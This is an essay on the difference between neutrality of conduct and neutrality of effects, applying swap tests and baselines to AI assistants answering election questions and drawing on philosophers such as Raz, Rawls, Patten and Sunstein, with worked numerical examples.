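# Neutrality as a behavioural policy and neutrality as an outcome

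## Two meanings of neutrality

Neutrality means not favouring any side in a dispute, a contest or a choice. People expect it of judges, referees, election officials and public broadcasters, and they have begun to expect it of AI assistants. The word has two meanings that people conflate in everyday speech. An agent can be neutral in how it acts, by following a rule that favours no side, or in its effects, by helping or hindering every side equally. Agents often achieve one kind of neutrality without the other, so a demand for neutrality is ambiguous unless the person making it specifies which kind they mean.

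When a voter asks an AI assistant about the two candidates in a local election, the assistant can respond in three ways that might be called neutral. It can decline to discuss them. It can describe both candidates' records in equal detail and with the same care over evidence. Or it can try to leave the race unchanged by choosing words that don't help either candidate gain on the other. The first two are ways of behaving, while the third aims at an outcome, and an assistant that pursued it might have to say more about one candidate than about the other.

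Voters seldom ask an AI assistant outright for a recommendation. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its assistant, Claude, from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations in the consumer app concerned elections or voting, and users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. They more often asked where candidates stand on an issue. The practical problem is therefore mostly how an assistant describes the sides, rather than whether it endorses one.

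### Neutral conduct

An agent has policy neutrality if its rule of conduct favours no side, whatever the consequences. "Policy" here means what the agent would do across all the requests it might receive. The term suits AI systems particularly well, because one system answers millions of people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave, suggests imagining 1,000 different users who all send the same message, and describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices".

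Policy neutrality takes two forms. Abstention means not acting, for example by refusing to answer, withholding an opinion or withdrawing from a case. Even treatment means acting alike towards each side, for example by giving each the same quality of help. The line between them is slightly blurred. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, describe a tactic they call avoidance, in which a model offers something related instead of an answer. A model asked what share of a budget should go to schools might reply that schools serve children from 5 to 18, and so abstain on the question while still responding.

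A little notation makes the idea exact. Following Fisher and colleagues, write M for the system, x for a request and M(x) for the response, with M(x) = ∅ for a refusal. Let σ be the operation that exchanges the two sides wherever they appear, so that σ turns "make the case for A's tax plan" into "make the case for B's tax plan". The policy M is neutral between A and B if, for every request x,

M(σ(x)) = σ(M(x)).

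An agent passes the swap test if swapping the sides in the request swaps them in the response and changes nothing else. Abstaining in both directions passes trivially, since a refusal mentions neither side and the swap leaves it unchanged (σ(∅) = ∅). A model that declines to write a joke about A but writes one about B fails, even if the refusal looks scrupulous to a user who sees nothing else. Fisher and colleagues likewise argue that one-sided refusals can bias a system as a whole.

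A language model can word its answer to the same question differently each time, so the natural fix is to compare probabilities: for every possible reply y, the probability of y in answer to x should equal the probability of σ(y) in answer to σ(x). But an assistant that tossed a fair coin to choose which of two candidates to endorse would pass this test, even though every voter would receive a partisan answer. Fisher and colleagues note that a model neutral in expectation can still be biased in specific instances. To rule out the coin toss, the test must also require that each reply to an even-sided question look the same after the swap, apart from the order in which the candidates appear.

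The result also depends on whether the tester swaps the subject of the question (A or B) or the person asking (a supporter of A or of B). For the asker, Fisher and colleagues write M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where K and L are two sets of information about the user. For example, someone who asks where to register to vote should get an informative answer in both a liberal state and a conservative one. They call this uniform neutrality, and under the same heading they ask that a model express similar sentiment about Trump and Obama. An assistant that tells A's supporters that A is the better candidate, and B's supporters that B is, fails uniform neutrality. But it passes the swap test if the user's loyalty counts as part of the request, because exchanging the sides everywhere also exchanges the endorsement. Fisher and colleagues list such mirroring as a separate type of neutrality, "reflective neutrality",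 and warn that it may reinforce users' existing biases.

Strict equality is too strong in one respect. Real candidates are not mirror images. If A voted for a bill and B voted against it, the swapped answer to "how did A vote?" would be a falsehood about B. Testers therefore compare selected features of the two responses instead of the responses themselves. Write g for a function that records those features, such as length, willingness to help, tone and strength of argument. The working test becomes

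g(M(σ(x))) = g(M(x)).

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind. The company sends a model matched requests from opposing political perspectives and compares the answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the opposing one in bullet points scores badly. The choice of g, which determines what the test compares, is a judgement, as Anthropic acknowledges. Models would rarely pass if words like "although" had to fall in the same place in both answers, but a test that compared only length would miss more persuasive wording on one side.

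### Neutral effects

Outcome neutrality is a property of effects: the agent's conduct helps or hinders each side equally, measured against a stated baseline. Let F_A(a) stand for side A's fortunes when the agent does a, and F_A(b) for A's fortunes in the baseline situation b. The change that the agent makes for A is

Δ_A = F_A(a) − F_A(b),

with Δ_B defined in the same way for B. The outcome is neutral if Δ_A = Δ_B. The sides need not end up level. A candidate who was twenty points ahead may stay twenty points ahead.

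The formula is less simple than the swap test because three of its ingredients are not part of the agent's conduct. One is the baseline against which help and hindrance are measured. If the baseline is the world in which the assistant says nothing, refusal is outcome-neutral by definition. If the baseline is instead what the voter would have learned from a decent local newspaper, refusal withholds information, and the loss probably falls harder on the candidate the voter has never heard of. Fisher and colleagues say that taking no action implicitly favours the stronger side. That claim needs a baseline other than inaction, and people who dispute it may simply have a different baseline in mind.

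The measure of benefit matters as much. In a two-way race the vote shares add up to 100%, so whatever A gains B loses, and the two changes can be equal only if both are zero. This is why outcome neutrality in the voter's case means leaving the race unchanged. If benefit is measured by the number of votes, both candidates can gain. If A has 600 votes and B has 400, and an assistant's reminders bring 100 new voters to each, the effect is neutral by votes gained, but A's share falls from 60% to about 58%. Measuring voters' knowledge of the candidates, or donations, would give other answers again.

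Measuring neutrality as an outcome also requires choosing a population, because one voter's question affects at most one vote, and any effect worth measuring is a total or an average over many people. An answer that moves as many people towards A as towards B in a representative sample of adults may still move more people towards A among those who consult the assistant, for example if they are younger or already lean one way.

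A tester can check policy neutrality from the assistant's conduct alone, by sending x and σ(x) and reading the replies. The check covers only the requests in the sample, and people can disagree about g, but it requires no voters or election results. Checking outcome neutrality requires knowledge of F_A(b), which describes a world that did not happen. Researchers can estimate it, usually by comparing people who used the assistant with similar people who did not, and the estimate holds for the baseline, measure and population they chose. Fisher and colleagues regard neutrality of consequences as hard to evaluate because outcomes are uncertain, and neutrality of intent as no easier because nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's true aims. The swap test needs no access to intentions, so a developer who privately hoped for A's victory could still build an assistant that passes it.

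Neither kind of neutrality guarantees the other. Even-handed descriptions of candidates A and B may affect voters unequally, for instance when one candidate is little known and has more to gain from any description. An assistant that aimed at equal effects would then have to treat the two differently, and so would fail the swap test. Political philosophers have long made a similar distinction for governments, between neutral aims or treatment and neutral effects.

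### Accuracy and the appearance of fairness

Accuracy is a separate standard. If a court has convicted candidate A of fraud, a true answer to "has either candidate broken the law?" hurts A. The assistant still passes the swap test if it would report a conviction of B in the same way, but its answer has very likely changed the race. Policy neutrality is compatible with facts that favour one side, as long as the agent applies one standard to both, but outcome neutrality often is not, because equal effects might require the assistant to hide the conviction or search for something damaging about B. Askell and colleagues ask for factual accuracy and even-handedness in the same paragraph of the constitution, which is coherent if "even-handed" describes conduct.

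Even that reading has a problem. Fisher and colleagues point out that the quality of the available information may differ between political viewpoints, so a model that tries to present equally strong material for both sides may end up repeating weaker or false claims for one of them. They also warn against "both-sidesism", the presentation of less credible views as equally valid. The problem arises when g includes strength of evidence and the evidence is stronger for one side. A more defensible g would record the effort and the standard of proof that the model applies to each side, and let the strength of the resulting case vary.

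Perceived neutrality is different again, because it depends on whether observers judge the agent fair, and so on the observers as much as the agent. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and states only that the current allocation is 30%. Some readers would take that as an endorsement of the figure. Users can also make the opposite error and see neutrality where there is none, since a single polite, balanced-sounding answer doesn't show how the model treats the other side's requests. In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues say that people of all political persuasions should be able to trust Claude and consider it fair, but they add that it should be "rightly seen" in this way. The word "rightly" means that a good reputation Claude's conduct did not earn would fall short of the aim.

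### A broadcaster, a judge and a language model

British broadcasters work under a standard of due impartiality, which means impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the subject and the programme. A news channel can hardly avoid covering an election, so the standard mostly concerns how the channel treats the parties and views it puts on air.

A judge hears both parties under the same procedure but has to rule for one of them, so the result cannot be equal. The law provides for recusal, in which a judge withdraws from a case because of actual or apparent partiality. Recusal is less disruptive than most forms of abstention because another judge can normally take over and the parties still get a decision.

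The remaining agent is a language model, a program that continues the text it is given. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers over a vast number of examples to bring its output closer to what they want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains that the company trains its models further on text formatted as conversations, in which the model plays only the assistant. Developers can also shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which they reward the responses they prefer. Anthropic has rewarded Claude in this way for political reticence, including for answers from which nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

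A system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, can change the model's political behaviour considerably without new training. A business that builds a product on a model can use one to request a one-sided voice. Askell and colleagues call refusal, in which the model declines to do what the user asked, "the null action", and say it is always compatible with the few absolute prohibitions they place on Claude. They deny that refusing is automatically safe, since unhelpful answers have downsides of their own.

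For a language model, the closest equivalent to a broadcasting code is a model specification, a developer's published statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision reorganised the guidance around five values and, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

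A specification describes intended behaviour, and models do not always follow it. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead, trains models towards it and tests them against it. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something contrary to the text, and it can never cover every situation that users will produce. A model may also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. A sentence in a specification that promises even-handedness is therefore evidence of what the developer intends. The swap test checks whether the model treats A and B alike, but neither the specification nor the test can establish how the model's answers affect the race.

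## Philosophical arguments about aims, treatment and effects

Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether a government should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their ideas of what makes a life worth living. A monk, a revolutionary socialist and a keen cricketer may live under the same government but hold different conceptions. Arneson (2003), in *Liberal neutrality on the good*, describes supporters of neutrality as wanting to extend the ideal of religious tolerance to every controversy about how to live. Philosophers have disagreed almost as much about what a neutral state would have to equalise as about whether a state should be neutral.

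### Help and hindrance in equal degree

Alan Montefiore, in *Neutrality and Impartiality* (1975), a book he edited about universities and politics, defined a neutral person as one who tries to help all the parties to a conflict equally, or to hinder them equally. His own example poses a problem for this definition. Two children are quarrelling, and each asks their father for support. The older and stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or gives both the same help or hindrance. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes Montefiore's admission that this may look like "a very odd form of neutrality" to the weaker child.

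Suppose the children are fighting over a toy, and the older one has a 90% chance of getting it whether the father coaches both or neither. His conduct is neutral, and so is the outcome if the baseline is his absence, because he has not changed either child's chances. But the younger child's chance is 40 percentage points below an equal one. A critic who objects that the father's abstention favours the stronger child has to argue that the younger one had a claim to an equal chance. Neither child would have such a claim if they were wrestling to find out who was stronger. Montefiore similarly argued that a referee who applies the rules neutrally expects the better team to win.

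Joseph Raz discussed the same family in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and concluded that neutrality and fairness are different. In some circumstances, acting neutrally is unfair and the agent has no reason at all to do it. This seems the best reply to the weaker child. The father's abstention may be both neutral and unfair. If the unfairness matters, he should intervene on the weaker child's side and stop calling himself neutral.

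Raz kept the idea of equal degrees and added conditions. A neutral agent must be able to affect the parties' fortunes, must help or hinder them equally, and must do so because the effect is equal. Raz called this principled neutrality. An agent who affects the parties equally while pursuing some other purpose has only by-product neutrality. For example, a government might cut all arts grants to balance its budget and happen to set back opera and folk music by the same amount. Both notions concern effects, so Raz's doubts about neutrality are mainly doubts about outcome neutrality.

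One of those doubts concerns inaction. Uruguay had no trade or other ties with either side in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Raz supposed that it could have supplied both with a useful commodity that only one of them was short of. If not helping counts as hindering, Uruguay was hindering the country with the shortage and had to start supplying it to be neutral. Yet as neutrality is commonly understood, Uruguay would have broken it by sending militarily useful goods to one side after the fighting began.

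Iwasa takes the case to show that both helping and not helping can be neutral or non-neutral, and that neutrality is therefore a chimera. That seems too quick, because the case fits at least as well with the more modest conclusion that failing to help is different from hindering and that ordinary usage respects the difference. Wojciech Sadurski, who answered Raz in 1990, tried to explain the difference in terms of what the warring parties could rationally expect. Ethiopia and Somalia had some idea of who their suppliers were when they went to war, and Uruguay took nothing from either by staying out. Iwasa objects that people can form different rational expectations in the same circumstances. This is true, though treaties and trade records would often settle what the parties could expect. A more serious weakness is that expectations depend on past practice, so a country that had armed Ethiopia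 for twenty years could pass Sadurski's test while continuing to arm it.

Raz also distinguished narrow from comprehensive neutrality. Narrow neutrality covers only what the parties want because of the conflict, such as weapons. Comprehensive neutrality covers everything relevant to the conflict, including food. A country that keeps selling grain to one belligerent can therefore be narrowly but not comprehensively neutral. Raz thought that disagreements about how to live are comprehensive, because people pursue a good life with everything they have and the state cannot single out anything as the "weapons". Sadurski replied that people can usually identify the specific resources and protections that a way of life requires. If a militantly atheist government bars a man from the priesthood, extra opportunities in sport or foreign travel will hardly satisfy him, but a state can be neutral about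 access to the priesthood, which is what he needs.

Iwasa thinks even this takes sides, because citizens who want a communal atheist society lose when the state protects religious freedom. He is right that the state cannot give the priest and the atheists the societies they each want, but it can let both recruit, build, and worship or decline to worship under the same rules. His objection therefore rules out equal effects on the two visions of society, but the state can still treat the people who hold them equally, unless the atheists' vision includes a right to close the churches.

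Iwasa argues that no state can be even approximately neutral, though approximate neutrality is a natural fallback because Raz defined neutrality by degrees of help. Suppose citizens want different amounts of a single good. If A wants −4 and B wants 6, the state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is 5 away from each. But if a third citizen, C, wants 1, no supply is equally far from what all three want. Iwasa adds that a supply of 1,000 would be nearly neutral, with distances of 1,004, 994 and 999, but that nobody wants it.

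The argument shows that three people who want different amounts of one good cannot all be equally satisfied. Its claim about approximation is weaker because it depends on comparing the distances as ratios. If we subtract the distances instead, the widest gap between two citizens is 10 at a supply of 1,000 and 5 at a supply of 1, so the ordinary compromise is also the more neutral policy. The example shows that outcome neutrality comes in degrees and that people have to choose how to measure it. Fisher and colleagues take a similar position on AI, saying that it can never be fully neutral in politics.

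### Neutral aims and neutral reasons

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) many of these critics had in mind, disliked the word "neutrality" because he thought some of its connotations were misleading and others suggested impracticable principles. In "The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good" (1988), he separated neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, reports that Rawls accepted the aim of ensuring that all citizens have an equal opportunity to advance any permissible conception of the good, which excludes conceptions that violate the principles of justice. Neutrality of effect is more demanding because the state would have to avoid making people more likely to adopt one conception than another, or cancel out that influence.

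Rawls thought neutrality of effect impracticable because any constitution, even a just one, influences which ways of life last and gain followers over the generations, and nobody can trace these influences well enough to counteract them. A sect that can keep its members only by using the state against rival churches will shrink under freedom of worship, and a liberal government neither can nor should prevent that. This is a strong argument against seeking equal effects on every way of life over the long run, but a weaker one in a small, well-defined case, such as a single subsidy, where officials may be able to estimate the effect and offset it.

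Rawls's formula is still partly about effects. "Equal opportunity" could mean equal prospects of success, and Raz read the doctrine of neutrality that way. Lehning finds this reading rather strong and asks only for a reasonable opportunity for each citizen.

In *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), Charles Larmore defended a procedural neutrality that restricts only the reasons a government may use to justify its decisions. Those reasons may not include the supposed intrinsic superiority of any conception of the good. For instance, a legislature could close shops on Sundays to give workers a shared day of rest, but not because God commanded it, even if the two statutes had identical wording. Larmore based this restriction on equal respect. Everyone can work out a conception of the good, so the state owes everyone reasons that do not presuppose somebody else's. A government that follows this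 restriction can still make decisions that leave some ways of life much worse off.

The restriction can also apply at different levels. Lehning borrows the philosopher Peter de Marneffe's distinction between legislative neutrality, which requires a neutral reason for every law, and constitutional neutrality, which requires only that neutral values justify the system of laws as a whole.

In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, Will Kymlicka (1989) defended Rawls by distinguishing neutral consequences from neutral justification. Critics had charged the liberal state with a bias towards individualistic ways of life, and Kymlicka replied that each of the three versions of this charge rests on a misinterpretation of liberal theory. He argued that Rawls could not have wanted equal consequences. Basic liberties allow people to compare ways of life and abandon those they find unattractive,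 so unpopular ways of life lose members. Fair shares of resources also go further for people with cheap tastes. If two citizens each have £20,000 to spend, the one who loves hiking will fulfil her plans more completely than the one who loves yachts, and equalising their success would mean paying the yachtsman more. Few liberals would restrict these liberties or subsidise yachts, which suggests that they never believed in a general duty to produce equal effects.

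In a 1990 paper, Arneson also distinguished aims from justifications, which gives three kinds of neutrality instead of two. For example, a government might try to strengthen the national church because it believes a strong church will prevent civil war. It aims to promote one faith, but its justification is peace, a reason that members of other faiths can share.

### Patten's neutrality of treatment

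Alan Patten thinks this classification leaves out the most useful kind of neutrality. His *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) divides policy-making into the state's intentions, the policy it adopts and the effects it can expect. Aims and justifications belong under intentions, and Raz's equal help and hindrance belongs under effects. Patten focuses on the policy itself. A state has what he calls neutrality of treatment if its policies accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. In the terms used so far, this is even treatment, a form of policy neutrality.

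Patten objects that judging neutrality by intentions lets too many policies count as neutral. Suppose legislators establish the majority's church because they expect citizens to respect a state that shares their religion, and they take no view on whether the church's teachings are true. Patten regards both their aim and their justification as neutral, since they want an effective state. Yet an established church is the textbook case of a state that isn't neutral.

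A defender of neutral intentions could answer that the legislators do intend to favour one church, as a means. Balint uses "intentional" broadly enough to cover this, and counts a state as non-neutral in intent if it knowingly and avoidably privileges some ways of life. By this definition, the established church is non-neutral in intent, and so are many policies whose unequal effects officials foresee and could avoid. This makes neutrality of intent much closer to neutrality of effect.

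Patten thinks neutrality of effects has the opposite defect, because almost no policy meets that standard. He follows Kymlicka and Arneson in arguing that even basic liberties fail it, since they make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to survive than a regime that locked people into them would. The table applies Patten's definitions to the established church and to a law of free worship under which one faith declines.

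| Kind of neutrality | What violates it | Church established for stability | Free worship, one faith declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Trying to make one conception more or less successful | Passes, on Patten's reading | Passes |
| Justification | A basic reason that judges the value of a particular conception | Passes | Passes |
| Effects | Making one conception more or less successful, against a baseline, without offsetting it | Fails | Fails, if the baseline is a regime that locks people in |
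| Treatment | Accommodating one conception more than its rivals | Fails | Passes |

Neutrality of treatment supports the conclusions most liberals want, but only if someone can measure treatment without measuring effects. Patten argues that this is possible, using the example of a philanthropist who divides money between two worthy projects. Suppose she has £100,000, and one project needs £70,000 to do as well as the other would with £30,000. Equalising success means a 70/30 split, while equalising treatment means giving each project £50,000. Patten acknowledges that money matters only because of what it can do, but the philanthropist can still count it before anyone knows the results.

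Two further examples show that unequal treatment need not have unequal effects, and that equal treatment can have them. In the first, the state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25%. The treatment is unequal even if the difference in tax does not change how many people follow either. In the second, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Softball has many players, while the town's few cricketers cannot find enough people for a game. Everyone has the same right to use the field, but softball gains far more. Patten chose this case to cover two measures of success that he adapted from Raz, which are how many people hold a conception and how easily they can realise it. Softball becomes easier to play and cricket hardly does, even if nobody changes their favourite sport.

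A state can treat people evenly in several ways. It can stay out, as when it separates church and state or leaves the supply of goods to the market. It can provide things that nearly everybody values, such as a fire service that protects synagogues along with all other buildings. Or it can provide different things for different groups on comparable terms, such as a skateboard park for some residents and squash courts for others. Patten stresses that even staying out relies on general rules, which the state defines and applies.

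Patten grounds the view in fairness. If a town put a special tax on lacrosse simply because its fans are so keen that they will pay, the tax would seem unfair even if the money went to schools. Patten argues that it denies lacrosse enthusiasts a fair opportunity for self-determination, by which he means the chance to pursue the conception of the good that they actually have. An income tax, by contrast, reduces what everyone can spend without singling out anyone's pursuits.

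Patten's paper uses a version of the weaker-child example in which a bully is beating up a weakling. Patten concedes that doing nothing is an odd way of not taking sides, and some philosophers infer that a fair state must promote equal success. He replies that the local authority would then have to raise cricket to the level of softball, or lower softball to the level of cricket, before it could claim to be impartial between them, whereas most people would think it impartial already. He adds that people who have their fair share of resources are responsible for their tastes if these are unpopular or expensive to satisfy.

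This reply works well for cricket, but the bully's victim is not suffering from an unpopular taste. A better answer, still within policy neutrality, is that the state can forbid anyone to assault anyone. This rule treats the bully and the victim alike but helps the victim much more. Montefiore's father could likewise forbid both children to hit. The objection that inaction favours the stronger side is a serious one against abstention, whether as a default or as a way to equal results. It does not defeat even-handed treatment, because even-handed rules can restrain the strong. Patten's view depends on the larger claim that justice concerns people's shares of resources rather than how well their lives go, which he doesn't claim to have proved.

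Patten developed the theory in his book *Equal Recognition* (2014). In a published reply, *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, Lister (2015) argues that Patten was too quick to drop neutrality of justification. If neutral reasons can support an established church, they are not enough, but they may still be necessary. For example, a government might fund every faith equally because, according to its official theology, one particular god wishes it. It would pass Patten's test but still justify its policy by a creed that many citizens reject. A state could satisfy both requirements, and Tahzib (2019) has proposed a "pluralist" account on which neutrality has consequential, justificatory and intentional dimensions.

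In another version of Lister's example, the philanthropist gives money for extracurricular activities to two schools, one in a rich neighbourhood that can easily raise its own funds and one in a poor neighbourhood that will struggle to raise any. Giving both the same sum treats them the same, but arguably not as equals. Equal treatment could mean the same amount per school, per pupil or per unit of need, and Lister thinks that only a theory of justice can settle which. The example shows that deciding what counts as equal treatment requires moral judgement, though treatment remains distinct from effects because all of these amounts can be fixed in advance.

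### The status quo as a baseline

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument about baselines in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week, because it held that the law interfered with freedom of contract. According to the summary in "Lochner's Legacy's Legacy" (Bernstein 2003), Sunstein argued that the justices of that era treated market ordering under the common law as part of nature rather than a legal construct, and used it as the baseline for judging what the state did. That baseline makes leaving hours to the market look like neutral inaction and limiting them look like taking sides. Sunstein calls this status quo neutrality and considers it a mistake, because courts and legislatures also made the rules of property and contract, which affect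 how well an employer or a baker can bargain.

Suppose that bakers worked fourteen hours a day under the existing rules and would have agreed to nine in a bargain between equals. A ten-hour limit saves them four hours compared with the existing rules, but leaves them working an hour longer than they would under the equal bargain. The same law, with the same effect, can therefore appear to favour the bakers or their employers, depending on the baseline. Bernstein disputes Sunstein's history of the Court, but the argument about baselines does not depend on any justice having reasoned in this way.

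Lister argues more generally that a policy has as many effects as it has alternatives, and that if the effects are equal against one alternative, they will usually be unequal against others. Raz's book contains a more sceptical version, which Iwasa endorses. In this version, different baselines always lead to conflicting verdicts and nobody has rational grounds to prefer one baseline, which would mean that calling an outcome neutral conveys no information.

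Some judgements about baselines are better than others, so the sceptical conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that every baseline embodies a judgement. Robert Nozick pointed out that a law against rape affects men and women differently compared with a state of nature. That is no reason to call the law non-neutral, because the prohibition is independently justified and there is no reason to treat a world without it as the standard. Someone who wants to use outcome neutrality can therefore state which baseline they chose and defend it on moral grounds. Sunstein's argument shows only that the existing state of affairs can't serve as a baseline without such a defence.

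In *Equal Recognition*, Patten defines neutrality of treatment "relative to an appropriate baseline", which he identifies with the policies that fair opportunity for self-determination requires. Lister points out that fair opportunity is also supposed to explain why the state should be neutral, and asks whether neutrality then adds anything to it. He answers that it does, because the baseline institutions may suit some citizens better than others. A state can manage without an official church, but its courts and parliament must use some language. Justice doesn't require that the language be English or French, and whichever the state picks, speakers of other languages are at a disadvantage.

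Lister suggests compensating the disadvantaged cultures in other areas of policy, so that the state comes closer to neutrality overall. The language case shows that policy neutrality also comes in degrees. A parliament that works in two of a country's three languages is not fully neutral, but it is more neutral than one that works in a single language. The problem of baselines affects both kinds of neutrality, though unequally. To compare two tax rates, a government needs to decide which goods are comparable, but it can then read the rates from the statute instead of estimating what would have happened otherwise.

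### Reasons for being neutral

The remaining objection is that neutrality itself rests on values. Iwasa quotes the legal philosopher Michael Perry, who argued that neutral politics has no neutral justification, since to defend it is to prefer it to theocratic or Stalinist politics. Thomas Nagel made a related criticism of Rawls in 1973. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society or their conception of the good, and Nagel thought this supposedly neutral standpoint already contained a liberal, individualistic view of how to live. According to the encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political*, the principle of neutrality cannot consistently require neutrality about all values if commitments such as equality or individual autonomy support it.

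Patten replies by accepting the premise. He distinguishes upstream neutrality, which is a master principle constraining every other justification, from downstream neutrality, which follows from values that are not claimed to be neutral. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden, which has also stayed neutral. This motive favours Sweden, but the policy is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. Similarly, constitution-makers could protect all speech regardless of content because they believe open argument reveals the truth.

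Perry's objection therefore defeats both policy neutrality and outcome neutrality if their supporters claim to rely on no values, but not if they adopt neutrality for a reason. That reason also limits whom the state must be neutral towards. In Patten's account, the state owes no neutrality to people whose conception of the good includes denying self-determination to others. A persecutor who demanded equal accommodation would be asking the state to give him a fair opportunity and deny one to his victims.

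Lister identifies a problem with this reply. If neutrality rests on a contestable value, opponents can start from a different one. A perfectionist, someone who thinks the state may act on judgements about which lives are better, could hold that meaningful work matters far more than wealth. She could define just institutions by how they distribute opportunities for meaningful work, and then treat all conceptions of the good equally from that baseline. Patten can argue that her baseline is wrong, but he cannot object merely that it depends on a controversial view of the good. For Lister, this is a reason to keep some requirement of neutral justification in choosing the baseline. Others may accept that people who disagree about justice will also disagree about neutrality.

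Patten allows some departures from neutrality, even among the conceptions of the good it protects. Arneson imagines a state that receives a windfall and can subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. Patten replies that lovers of musicals might still suffer if opera drew away enough of the audience to make tickets to musicals more expensive. He accepts that a modest subsidy would be defensible if it kept opera from vanishing, though he says it would still be slightly unfair. He thinks the reason to be neutral is stronger when a policy touches religion, sexuality or family life, where the state needs an especially compelling reason to depart from neutrality.

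## Why equal treatment rarely has equal effects

In Patten's example, opening a field to every team sport helped softball far more than cricket, because the town had enough softball players to use it. Any two sides can differ in their responsiveness, which is how much a side's fortunes change for a given amount of treatment. An agent that treats two sides alike will help one more than the other unless they are equally responsive.

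### The algebra of unequal gains

Let t_A be the amount of treatment that side A gets, such as the number of users who see its profile, and let r_A be its responsiveness. In the simplest case, A's gain over a world without the treatment is

Δ_A = r_A t_A,

and B's gain is Δ_B = r_B t_B. If both sides get the same treatment t, the difference between their gains is

Δ_A − Δ_B = (r_A − r_B) t.

Equal treatment achieves outcome neutrality only if the two sides are equally responsive or the agent does nothing. If responsiveness (r) differs and both sides benefit from treatment (t), equal gains require t_A / t_B = r_B / r_A, so a side that is half as responsive needs twice as much treatment. Two real candidates may be close to equally responsive, but they will rarely match exactly.

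Economists have studied the same conflict in medicine. *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) considers groups of patients who respond differently to a treatment. If a drug cures 60% of one group and 30% of another, giving it to half of each group cures 30% of the first and 15% of the second. Equal cure rates would require treating the second group at twice the rate of the first. Manski credits Dominitz (2003) with what appears to be the first formal analysis of such a conflict, in police searches of cars for drugs. If crime rates differ between races, the police cannot simultaneously equalise the rates at which they search drivers, find drugs, detain the innocent and catch the guilty.

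Machine learning researchers have often measured equal treatment by demographic parity, which requires a program to give every group favourable decisions at the same rate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that demographic parity measures equal outcomes rather than equal treatment, and proposes comparing how strongly each input influences the program's decisions for each group. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) says that political neutrality, like fairness, has interpretations that nobody can satisfy all at once.

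The formula assumes that gains are proportional to treatment. In practice, a tenth leaflet usually produces a smaller gain than the first, so responsiveness falls as treatment rises. Equal treatment then gives both sides equal gains only at amounts where their gain curves meet, so a policy that is neutral in its effects at one amount may not be at another.

The formula also leaves out any effect of one side's treatment on the other. In a two-way race, every vote that A takes from B counts twice in the margin, but the margin is still unchanged only if r_A t_A = r_B t_B, so equal treatment still shifts it whenever r_A and r_B differ. If information about B puts voters off, r_B is negative. As long as A benefits from exposure, no positive amounts of treatment can then give the two sides equal gains, and the only outcome-neutral policy is to say nothing about either.

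Responsiveness may also depend on the rule itself. If an assistant publishes equal profiles, an unknown candidate can spend less on introducing herself and more on attacking her opponent. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) analyses a similar problem for programs that classify people who adapt to the classification. If the designer can vary the consequences attached to a verdict, the program can always be equally accurate for different groups by two standard measures, but the groups then face unequal consequences. The paper also identifies exactly when setting the same consequences for every group must lead to unequal results.

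### An example with 1,000 undecided users

Suppose 1,000 undecided voters consult an assistant. Of these, 100 have not heard of candidate A and a different 700 have not heard of candidate B. The assistant shows everyone two profiles of equal length and quality. Each profile wins the votes of 10% of the people who learn of a candidate from it and has no effect on anyone else. A gains 10 votes and B gains 70, because seven times as many people learn of B from his profile.

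The assistant could equalise the gains by showing B's profile to only 100 of the 700 people who have not heard of him. Or it could refuse to discuss either candidate. The table compares the three policies by their effect on B's position relative to A.

| Policy | Votes A gains | Votes B gains | Change in B's margin, against no assistant | Change in B's margin, against equal profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
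| Equal profiles for everyone | 10 | 70 | +60 | 0 |
| B's profile for 100 of the 700 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −60 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | −60 |

Refusal is neutral compared with a world without the assistant, but it leaves B a net 60 votes worse off than in a world where the assistant answers. We can't determine from the arithmetic which comparison is right, which is the problem Raz and Sunstein raised about baselines. The first baseline is reasonable for a newly launched assistant that few people use. The second is more plausible once voters rely on the assistant and have stopped reading local news.

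Another drawback of rationing B's profile is that it takes 60 votes from B without giving A any, and 600 people never learn who B is. Philosophers call this kind of equality levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a medical case in which enforcing equal treatment rates could leave both groups worse off, because some patients in one group would get a treatment that harms them while some in the other would miss one that helps. Levelling up is hardly more attractive in the election, because A would need a profile seven times as persuasive as B's. To gain 70 votes, it would have to win over 70 of the 100 people who had not heard of her.

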